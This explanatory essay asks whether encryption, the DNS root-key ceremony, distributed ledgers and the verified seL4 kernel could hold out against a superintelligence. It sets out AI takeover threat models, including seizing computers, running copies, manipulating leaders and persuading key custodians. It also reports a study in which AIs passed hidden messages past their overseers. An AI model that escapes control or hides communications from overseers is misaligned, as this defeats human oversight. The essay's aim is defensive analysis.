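# Can technology be built that a superintelligence could not control? Small and distributed systems examined

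## What being beyond an AI's control would mean

Most research on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence concerns how to train, test and correct the AI itself. A smaller body of work concerns whether people can build devices and networks that a machine far cleverer than they are could not take over, override or turn against their owners. The candidates include encryption keys, small programs backed by a mathematical proof, power stations that staff can run by hand, and ledgers that thousands of strangers maintain together.

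Engineers designed nearly all of these systems to keep out criminals, spies and governments, or to withstand storms. The claim that they would also keep out a superintelligence goes further, and nobody can test it directly because no superintelligence exists.

### The attacker

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defines it similarly and stresses the words "virtually all", which exclude systems that beat people only at a limited set of tasks, such as chess engines.

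A superintelligence could not do everything, even though the definition sets no upper limit on its abilities. Physics imposes some limits. The Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), an interview with the researcher Anders Sandberg, discusses energy, data centres and waste heat as bottlenecks. The rules of a game can impose others. Careful play at noughts and crosses always earns at least a draw, so no opponent, however intelligent, can beat a careful child at it. But that guarantee covers only the game itself, and an opponent could still try to win by distracting the child, bribing her, or tampering with the board while she was out of the room.

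A system that has gone ten years without a breach has withstood only the people who attacked it in that time, which is weak evidence that it would withstand a far more able attacker. Arguments that do not depend on the attacker's ability, such as the fact that a lock with no radio cannot receive a radio command from anyone, give much better grounds for confidence.

### What control covers

Capturing a system means gaining the power to read, alter, impersonate or command it against its owners' wishes. For example, a laboratory door might have an electronic lock that staff open with their phones and whose software the maker updates over the internet. An attacker might read the lock's log to learn who comes and goes, alter the list of permitted phones, impersonate one of those phones, or command the lock to open by sending an instruction that seems to come from the maker.

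Switching off or destroying the lock is different from controlling it, because the attacker only stops it working and gains no power over it. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the designer made the lock behave when it fails. Some electronic locks open when the power fails so that people can escape a fire, and switching one of those off serves an attacker as well as controlling it would.

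A superintelligence could also gain control of a system by persuading the people who run it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common), takes this danger very seriously. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes at length a passage in which he asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. Given long enough to talk, could you get the child to sign a paper setting you free? Buterin's instinct, which he has not tested, is a strong yes, and he thinks people giving orders to a superintelligence would be in the child's position. Nielsen finds this plausible but too quick, because chess computers far outplay people and people are still in charge of chess. He is right that being better at a task does not by itself bring power over those who are worse at it. But unlike the slave in Buterin's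 example, a chess engine has no aims outside the game and cannot talk to anybody.

Persuasion doesn't quite fit the definition of capture, since the caretaker opens the door willingly. It seems best to count it as capture when the caretaker consents because of deception or threats, because the attacker then controls the lock and the owners would have refused if they had known who was asking.

### Capture and destruction

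A system can resist capture without being able to survive destruction, and vice versa. Burning an encrypted disc destroys the data without revealing it. A newspaper with a hundred thousand copies in circulation is nearly impossible to destroy, but anyone can read it. Designers often have to give up some of one property to gain more of the other. For example, keeping spare copies of a key in different places protects the owner against fire but makes it easier for a thief to find one.

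Which of the two matters more depends on the disaster. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on how people and AIs might live together, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how an AI that had broken into insecure computers could go on to seize power. It might take over most of the world's computers and run millions of cooperating copies of itself. It might also use the stolen computing power to make itself more intelligent, manipulate the leaders of major powers, or get people under its control to cripple everyone else with weapons of mass destruction. The first two methods require the AI to capture working computers, so a machine it could destroy but not control would be no use to it. Such a machine offers very little protection against the weapons, because the city around it could still be bombed.

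Buterin has a shorter list, quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist: the AI hacks our computers, creates a "super-plague", or convinces people to distrust one another. Secure devices directly address only the hacking. They can't stop a biological virus, though they might help a little with the other two threats, for instance by letting people check who sent a message.

### Routes of attack and the trusted base

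An attacker can defeat a system by five routes: its mathematics, its program, its hardware, physical force or supplies, and its people. The laboratory lock is vulnerable to all five. It uses a cipher to recognise a phone, and somebody may find a fast way to solve the mathematical problem that the cipher relies on. Even if the mathematics is sound, the program may contain a mistake. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "computer security"*, writes that AI systems are getting better at both finding and patching such mistakes, which helps attackers and defenders alike. The chip may differ from its design because of a fault or because someone at the factory added something. An attacker could also break the lock with an axe, cut off its electricity or spare parts, or work through people such as the caretaker or the employee at the manufacturer who approves software updates.

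An attacker needs only one route, so a stronger cipher does not make a door safer if its caretaker will open it for anyone who sounds plausible. Routes also differ in how much effort they take to repeat. An attacker who finds a working attack on a program can repeat it on a million copies with almost no extra effort, but has to take an axe to every door in person. An AI would need a robot for that, or a person it had paid or fooled. Greater intelligence might reduce the effort of travelling, but it is hard to see how it could eliminate it.

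In security engineering, a system's trusted base is the set of parts that must all work as intended for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means only that the claim relies on these parts, not that they deserve trust. A mechanical lock has a small trusted base. The claim that the door stays shut relies on the bolt, the cylinder, the frame, the people who hold keys and the locksmith who cut them. An app-controlled electronic lock also relies on most of these, plus a chip, the chip's program, a radio, the app, every phone with the app on it, those phones' operating systems, the maker's servers, the maker's signing key for updates, and the staff who can use that key.

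A long base can be unreliable even when each part is very likely to be sound, because the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each part independently has a 99 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that every part is sound is then 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, for a base of 5 parts, and 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, for a base of 40.

The mechanical lock is still not strong. A practised burglar can open many such locks in minutes, but has to be at the door to do it. A trusted base always belongs to a particular claim. For the claim "nobody can open this door from another country", the mechanical lock's base is even smaller, because the lock has no part that could receive a message. The base then includes only the people with keys, whom an attacker abroad can still telephone.

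### Why people scatter systems

A trusted base is secure only if every part of it is, so adding parts weakens it. But if a defender sets up many copies of a system and needs only one to survive, each added copy improves the defender's odds.

Suppose that ten sites each hold a full copy of an archive, and that an attacker has an even chance of destroying the copy at any one of them. If the ten outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys every copy with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose that all ten sites run the same program, and that the attacker can destroy the copies only by finding a flaw in it. If the chance of finding one is even, the attacker destroys all ten copies half the time and none otherwise, so the nine extra sites add no protection.

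Real systems lie somewhere between these cases, and the shared flaw tends to dominate. Say that there is a one-in-ten chance of a flaw common to every site, and that otherwise the sites fall independently at even odds. The chance of losing everything is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

or just over 10 per cent. Going from ten sites to twenty shrinks the second term to less than one in a million and leaves the total at 10 per cent. Beyond the first few sites, a defender does better to spend money on making the sites differ than on adding more of them. Ethereum's developers try to do this. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik's latest blog post elaborates on his views regarding technological optimism* (2023), they aim to ensure that no single codebase controls more than half of the network of computers that vote on the ledger.

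Even with different codebases, the sites' chances of falling to a superintelligence would not be fully independent. The "even chance" partly reflects ignorance about how able the attacker is, and the attacker is the same at every site. If it can break the first site, that is some reason to expect it to break the second, even if the two share no code. It could also learn from the first attempt. A storm has no skill to carry from one site to the next and does not learn, so experience with storms and equipment failures makes scattered systems look safer than they would be against a planner.

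Copies have another drawback when the archive is confidential, because a single breach is enough to leak it. If ten independent sites each have an even chance of being breached, the probability of a leak is 1023/1024. If the sites all share one flaw with an even chance of being exploited, the probability is only 1/2. Cryptographers therefore often prefer to divide a secret among several holders, a set number of whom must act together to use it, rather than give each holder the whole secret.

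### From the cypherpunks to Buterin

People wanted to put things out of a powerful adversary's reach long before they worried about AI. The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who gathered around a mailing list in 1992, wanted privacy from governments and large companies. They didn't expect any authority to grant it, so they set out to write encryption software and give it away. Part of the appeal was that a good cipher is no easier to break when a court, which can compel people, orders it opened.

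*Gaming the Future*, a book from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller, applied a similar outlook to AI. Miller came to the subject from security engineering, and Foresight describes him as a pioneer of smart contracts (agreements that a program carries out) and the main designer of two programming languages for secure distributed computing. The three authors ask how civilisation can cooperate and defend itself better, and how it can do both once AIs take part. In her updated version of the book, Duettmann (2024) argues that any good future needs computer security at every level, from the hardware to the screen, and that designers have to build it in from the start. She sees the cryptocurrency business as a testing ground because thieves attack it constantly, so insecure software fails quickly and the software that remains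 has survived real attacks.

The book also applies dispersal to minds, favoring many AIs with different goals over one dominant AI. This is partly because a country that expected a rival to build a dominant AI first would have reason to attack beforehand. In the chapter that quotes Ord, Foresight Institute takes the United States Constitution as a model, because its framers set institutions against one another and accepted slower government to avoid tyranny. The chapter also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1988 that AI systems could control other AI systems.

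This is the same calculation as for the ten sites, with AIs in place of archives, and it also assumes independence. A study by De Witt and colleagues, described in the same chapter, gives reason to doubt that assumption. In the study, an AI held inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. It answered a question about investing with a remark about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI recovered the hidden warning from the remark. AIs that can pass messages without their overseers noticing may not check one another at all. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the book, calls the book "very optimistic" about AIs being cooperative.

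Buterin brought these ideas to a much larger audience in November 2023 with "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The essay introduced d/acc, his programme to speed up defensive, decentralised technologies ahead of offensive ones. In passages Nielsen reproduces, Buterin objects to plans for saving the world that give a small group extreme and opaque power and trust them to use it well. He cites Switzerland as a place where free government lasted partly because the country was hard to invade. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restates the aim as safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

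Buterin has his own doubts about a balance among many AIs. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10 per cent more powerful than another stays 10 per cent more powerful. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's advantage widens. In the worst case, somebody makes a single large discovery, uses it to find all the others first, and takes over everything. Scattered defences would then face one attacker with no rival to restrain it, and most of the equipment it attacked would belong to people who had never had much reason to secure it. To address that last problem, Buterin suggests making the owner or operator of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm.

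## Encryption keys and the people who hold them

Encryption comes closest of the candidate defences to a guarantee that holds however capable the attacker is. A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a long random number, and anyone with the key can unscramble it. An attacker without the key can guess it, look for a mathematical shortcut, or get it from the people who hold it. Physics rules out guessing a long enough key. For almost every cipher in use, though, nobody knows whether a shortcut exists, and a superintelligence might find one.

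### Guessing a 256-bit key

A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. If a computer picked the key at random, it has no pattern, so intelligence doesn't help in guessing it. A more intelligent attacker could only build machines that try the possible keys faster, and those machines need energy.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the machine's temperature in kelvin. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, that comes to

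1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 2.7 × 0.693 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

The sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough for about 2¹⁸⁸ bit changes. Counting through 2²⁵⁶ keys, without testing any, changes at least one bit at every step, so it would take 2²⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁸⁸ = 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) years of the sun's entire output. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes controlling AI with cryptography, makes a similar calculation from processor speeds. It estimates that if eight billion people each contributed a 128-core processor, and every core tested one key per clock cycle, the search would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. A superintelligence could design better processors, so the energy calculation is the stronger of the two.

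The energy calculation does not cover reversible computers, which could run each of their steps backwards, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information and they need not erase any. Nobody has built a practical one, and it would still have to work through the keys. Even 10³⁰ such machines, each testing 10²⁰ keys a second, would need more than 10¹⁹ years.

Quantum computers offer a better shortcut. They could use an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 to find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the full number. Energy would no longer rule out the search, but it would still take too long. At a billion steps a second, one machine would need about 10²² years. A hundred machines would finish only ten times sooner, so finishing within a year would take about 10⁴⁴ machines. Shorter keys have much less margin, so cautious designers choose 256 bits over 128.

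### Secrets that no calculation can reveal

The one-time pad, a very old-fashioned cipher, would withstand even an attacker with unlimited computing power. Two people share a list of random numbers in advance, and the sender shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by the next number on the list. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QXKT. If the shifts were 9, 9, 25 and 16, the message was HOLD. If they were 11, 12, 6 and 15, it was FLEE. Every other four-letter message also fits exactly one list of shifts, and all the lists are equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns nothing about the message except its length, and greater intelligence would not help. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s without assuming that any problem is hard to solve.

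The proof requires the list to be random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Those conditions make the pad too cumbersome for most purposes, since two people who can safely exchange a list that long could often have exchanged the message itself. A pad also does not prevent tampering. An attacker who correctly guesses that the message is HOLD can change the scrambled letters so that the receiver reads FLEE, unless the sender adds a separate check against alteration.

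Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, gives the same kind of protection to a secret divided among several people. It is the standard example of a threshold scheme, in which a set number of holders must act together to use a key or give a command. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line

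y = 7 + 5x (modulo 17),

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The holders receive the points on the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are (1, 12), (2, 0) and (3, 5). The secret is the value at x = 0.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. The first two holders subtract to find the slope, 0 − 12 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17, and then subtract the slope from the value at x = 1 to get the secret, 12 − 5 = 7. The first and third holders calculate 5 − 12 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, and divide by 2 to get the same slope of 5. A holder with only the point (1, 12) learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 12, for example, and a secret of 3 would mean a slope of 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that point, and all the lines are equally likely. To require three holders, the owner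 uses a curve with an x² term, and each additional holder required adds the next power of x. Real systems use a far larger prime than 17.

A superintelligence's greater intelligence would not help it learn the secret from one stolen share. It could still steal a second share, or wait until the holders combined theirs and steal the secret from the computer they used.

### Ciphers that rest on unproved hardness

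Most encryption uses a short key to protect a great deal of data. With enough scrambled text, usually only one key gives a sensible message, so the text contains all the information needed to identify the key. The encryption is then secure only if finding the key takes too long. Nobody has proved this for any cipher in common use, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

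Wang and colleagues write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break such a system only by trying every key, provided that the hardness assumptions hold and the keys do not leak. Their claim depends almost entirely on those two conditions. If a hardness assumption is false, an extremely intelligent AI is the attacker most likely to discover that.

The risk varies between ciphers. In a secret-key cipher such as AES, the most widely used, both parties hold the same key, and the designers can make the cipher as messy as they like. In public-key encryption, anyone can scramble a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can unscramble it. Digital signatures use the same idea, so that only the private key's owner can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The two keys have to be mathematically related, and an attacker may be able to exploit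 the relation. RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of working out which two primes were multiplied to produce a large number, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could find them quickly.

That discovery led the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a contest for post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers too. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round after years of review. In 2022 two mathematicians in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke it on an ordinary computer in about an hour. The key mathematics had been in print since 1997, but nobody had connected it with SIKE. An AI that had read the whole literature might be unusually good at making such connections.

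### What AI has found so far

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two mathematical attacks on cryptography that researchers had found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. As recently as March, the survey *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* had stated that language models could not attack the mathematics of ciphers, though they could find mistakes in the programs that use them.

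One attack was on HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST contest. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, while Anthropic's Mythos model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The man supervising it was not a specialist in the field and mostly managed the project. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja złamała szyfr w 60 godzin*, the attack cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest version, a test target, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, or under four hours on one server. For HAWK-512, which is intended for real use, the work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far out of reach. HAWK is now out of the contest. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that its designers withdrew it, while Information Age's *Did Anthropic's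 AI really just break data encryption?* attributes the decision to NIST.

The other attack targeted a weakened form of AES that uses 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it does not break full AES. The Decoder reports that the model's initial output was that further progress was impossible, and that it continued only after a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas. An AI's failure to break a cipher is therefore weak evidence that the cipher is secure.

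Attackers can sometimes break a cryptographic design without solving the hard mathematical problem it relies on. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) set AI agents to work on published designs and checked their findings by hand. Eight designs failed to do what their designers claimed. In every case, the flaw was in how the design used the hard problem, and the assumption that the problem is hard still held.

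AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) credits Claude Fable with disproving the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and warns that the assumptions behind public-key encryption could be next. OpenAI had earlier announced progress on ten problems that had stalled for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each, though Willison (2026) notes that it did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without a result. In August, Schneier (2026) argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were still nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. If he is right, AI models less capable than the best humans have already damaged a serious candidate for a standard, and a superintelligence may be able to do more.

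The most important result so far came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which NIST's main post-quantum standards rely. The release followed two weeks of rumours, including false claims that RSA had been broken. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack on the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of lattice encryption. Reviewers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

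ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys small, and Anthropic says the attack nevertheless lowers its long-term confidence in them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports a group of outside cryptographers' assessment that if engineers enlarged the standards in a certain way, resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether improvements could ever threaten the keys people use.

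The cryptographers recommend continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, choosing the highest security level that each use allows, and combining schemes built on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. They also want systems that let engineers replace a broken scheme quickly. Quick replacement is sensible, but it can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of AI code-breaking, notes that a single break affects every system built on a scheme and can also undo the security of past systems.

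The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is now choosing its new encryption schemes. The exception would be if AI undermined all the hard problems that public-key encryption relies on. Even then, secret-key ciphers might survive. People would have to meet or use couriers to exchange keys, as governments did for centuries, which would be very inconvenient but would still allow secrecy. Against a superintelligence, it seems reasonable to trust one-time pads and secret sharing most, long-key ciphers such as AES-256 next, and public-key schemes least.

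### The ceremony for the internet's root key

Even with a perfect cipher, someone must still guard the key. One of the most carefully guarded keys belongs to the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Each level of the directory authenticates the level below, and the whole chain depends on a root key at the top. ICANN (2026), the non-profit that coordinates the system, explains that computers use this key to check that answers are genuine and unaltered. Anyone who captured it could make false answers appear genuine. The precautions are meant to stop thieves and dishonest insiders, so applying them to a superintelligence is an inference.

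The private half of the key sits inside hardware security modules, computers built to use a key without revealing it. A module can destroy its key if it detects tampering. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the custodians, explains that staff never connect the modules to a network and switch them on only under strict procedures. An AI on the internet therefore has no connection through which to command a module, provided the chip inside matches its design.

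Ondřej Filip describes four filmed ceremonies a year, which alternate between two sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. A month or two before each ceremony, the company Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signing for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Verisign holds the working key that signs the directory day to day, and the root key signs that working key.

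On the day of the ceremony, the participants pass through several nested security zones. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the key, bars the administrator who runs the ceremony from entering the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. Two safe controllers then open two safes, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. One holds the modules and the other holds the cards that activate them. The cards are kept in deposit boxes, each of which opens only with both the administrator's key and the key of the officer assigned to that box.

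The officers are volunteers from the internet community, seven for each site. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module, and no officer may be affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign. Every officer's card has the same PIN, which IANA prints in the policy, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and the people in the room. Staff check that the file came from Verisign, and the module signs it. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days and normally has to expire within 180 days, which limits the damage from a bad one. Afterwards the staff shut the module down, seal it in a numbered, tamper-evident bag, and return it to the safe.

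Both sites also keep encrypted backups. Secret sharing divides the key to those backups among seven other volunteers, and any five can rebuild it.

The root key has changed only twice since it came into use in 2010. ICANN postponed the first change by a year, to October 2018, because some computers did not seem ready for the new key. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), write that the pandemic delayed the second change by forcing officers to attend remotely, and that staff then had to retire a key made in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the modules. Staff bought modules from another company, generated the present key in 2024 and published its public half in January 2025. That key began signing on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN said the change had gone as planned and that reports of some affected systems were under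 review, according to a notice from the Japanese registry JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception. Auditors can check only whether staff followed the procedures, and the mathematics may be the weaker part. The root key is a 2048-bit RSA key whose public half anyone can download. An attacker who could work out the private half from it would not need to enter either building. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace RSA with an elliptic-curve scheme, but a large quantum computer would break both, and NIST plans to phase out both families by 2030. A signing key hides no old messages, so replacing it before anyone breaks it is a complete remedy.

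### Persuading the custodians

An attacker who can't defeat the mathematics or the modules might try to persuade the officers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current AI is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute first released in June. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

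Top performers among the human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The AI's average effect was still larger than that of any human group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in ratings against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
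| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching did not eliminate the AI's lead over the debaters. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI match the debaters' message length and speed. Normally it sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater sent 54 words in 95 seconds. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

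In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Its effect in the policy conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later.

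Changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is much easier than persuading an officer to break published rules on camera, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often an AI would succeed with a custodian. They do suggest that custodians could protect themselves by refusing to discuss their duties in live chats and by waiting several weeks before acting on an unusual request. Current AI seems to depend on making a large number of claims. A superintelligence might not, in which case these precautions might do little.

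The quorum is supposed to make up for the weakness of individuals. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of winning over each officer, independently, the chance of winning over at least three of seven is only about 2.6 per cent. If the chance with each officer is one in two, the attacker gets three or more 77 per cent of the time. The quorum becomes less safe than a single custodian once the chance with each officer exceeds about one in four, because the attacker has seven people to try and needs only three. Requiring five of seven would reduce the attacker's chance in the one-in-two case from 77 per cent to 23.

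The officers' decisions may not be independent either. A quorum protects well against one officer who takes a bribe, gives in to blackmail or loses a key, because the others have no such reason to go along, but it protects poorly against a false story that would convince any conscientious person. During the rumours of November 2026, for instance, somebody could have told all the officers that RSA had been broken and that only an emergency ceremony would save the internet. Three honest officers might then activate the key for the wrong purpose, and the module would sign a bad file just as it would a good one, unless the staff's checks caught the fraud first.

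A higher threshold also makes a system easier to block. An attacker who wants only to stop the signing can keep five of a site's seven officers away, and destroying three of the seven backup shares would stop their holders from rebuilding the backup key. IANA therefore requires emergency procedures for a ceremony that too few custodians can attend. Any such procedure has to work without some of the custodians, so an attacker may find it easier to cause the emergency than to persuade three officers.

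## seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof

A module that protects a key runs a program, and a mistake in it can reveal a key that nobody could have guessed. Programmers look for mistakes mostly by testing, which can't cover everything. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

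Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a written specification, can cover every input at once. Buterin (2026), in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, illustrates this with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number is the sum of the two before it. Every third number is even and the others are odd. The list never ends, so nobody could check this number by number. But the first three numbers are odd, odd and even, so the next three must be odd (odd + even), odd (even + odd) and even (odd + odd), and the same reasoning applies to every three after that. A program is also a mathematical object, and similar reasoning can establish what it will do for any input.

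The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Sydney first verified in 2009.

### What a microkernel does

An operating system controls which memory and devices each program may use. Its kernel is the part that runs with full privileges over the hardware, so a mistake there can expose everything on the machine. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the system's creators, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code and cites a rule of thumb of one to three mistakes per thousand lines. Even at the lower rate, 40 million lines would contain 40,000 mistakes. An attacker needs only one that affects security, though most don't.

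A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full privileges. File storage, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs, and the kernel stops these from interfering with one another. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. By the same rule of thumb, an unverified kernel of that size would contain between 10 and 36 mistakes. That is a great improvement, but other small kernels have had critical flaws, including the commercial systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

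Small size also makes a proof practical. The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools, and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 24 for each of the kernel's 8,500 lines of C code. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long would need about 1,100 person-years, and one a thousand times as long would need 11 million. Splitting a program into separate modules reduces the effort, but the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too closely for this to help much.

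### From the specification to the running program

The specification describes what each kernel operation should do, but not how. For example, it might require that a program's request to share a page of memory succeed only if the program has the right to share that page, and that nothing else change. The C code has to achieve this by altering tables in memory, where a mistake could easily change something else.

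To connect the two, the researchers defined a correspondence R between states of the specification and states of the C program. They then proved, for every operation, a statement of this form:

if R(a, c) holds and the code moves from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

The kernel's code and its specification correspond when the system starts, so they still correspond after any number of operations. Even if an attacker makes millions of requests, in any order, the kernel will do only what the specification allows. The proof also rules out kernel crashes and the memory errors behind many attacks on ordinary systems.

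A compiler translates the kernel's C code into the binary instructions that the computer runs. The compiler that the seL4 team uses has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains mistakes, so the team uses a separate set of tools to prove that the binary behaves as the first proof assumes the C code does. The compiler then no longer has to be trusted, because this second proof should fail if the compiler mistranslates the kernel.

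### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could follow a bad specification perfectly, so the researchers also proved theorems about the specification itself. Those theorems hold for the code too.

The theorems concern capabilities, which are tokens that let a program use a particular object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program. A program can't forge one. Under the integrity theorem, a program can't alter data unless its capabilities authorise it to. If a drone's camera software has a capability for the camera but none for the flight controls, an attacker who takes over that software still can't steer the drone through the kernel.

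Confidentiality is harder to state because its definition involves comparing two possible runs of the machine. Suppose the runs differ only in a secret held by one program. If a second program with no authority to read the secret observes the same things in both runs, it can't have learned anything about the secret. Greater intelligence would not help it, just as it would not help someone who intercepted a message encrypted with a one-time pad.

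Capabilities also protect privileged programs from being tricked into using their rights on an attacker's behalf. This can happen in many operating systems because they check who is making a request. Under seL4, the attacker would have to supply a capability for the object it wants to reach, which it doesn't have. A program must also supply, from its own share, any memory the kernel needs to handle its requests, so it can't exhaust the memory of other programs.

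All of this depends on the owner assigning capabilities sensibly. If a designer gives the camera software a capability for the flight controls, the kernel will let the software use those controls.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the startup code and a small amount of code written directly in processor instructions are correct, and that the researchers understood the hardware. Heiser writes that if the chip is faulty, or someone makes it misbehave by physical means, "all bets are off". Whether owners can check their chips is a separate problem.

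The confidentiality theorem also doesn't cover leaks through timing, because its model of the processor leaves out how long instructions take. Programs on one processor share some of its internal memory, so one program can sometimes learn about another by measuring how long its own work takes. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney reports progress on proving protection against such leaks, but the work is unfinished.

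The proofs also apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core, while most phones and laptops have several. The version that limits how much processor time each program gets is still unverified, and Heiser expects its proof in 2027. Coverage varies by chip type. In March 2026, seL4 still had no confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which are very common. According to the summit abstracts, the firm Proofcraft has since extended the security proofs to them.

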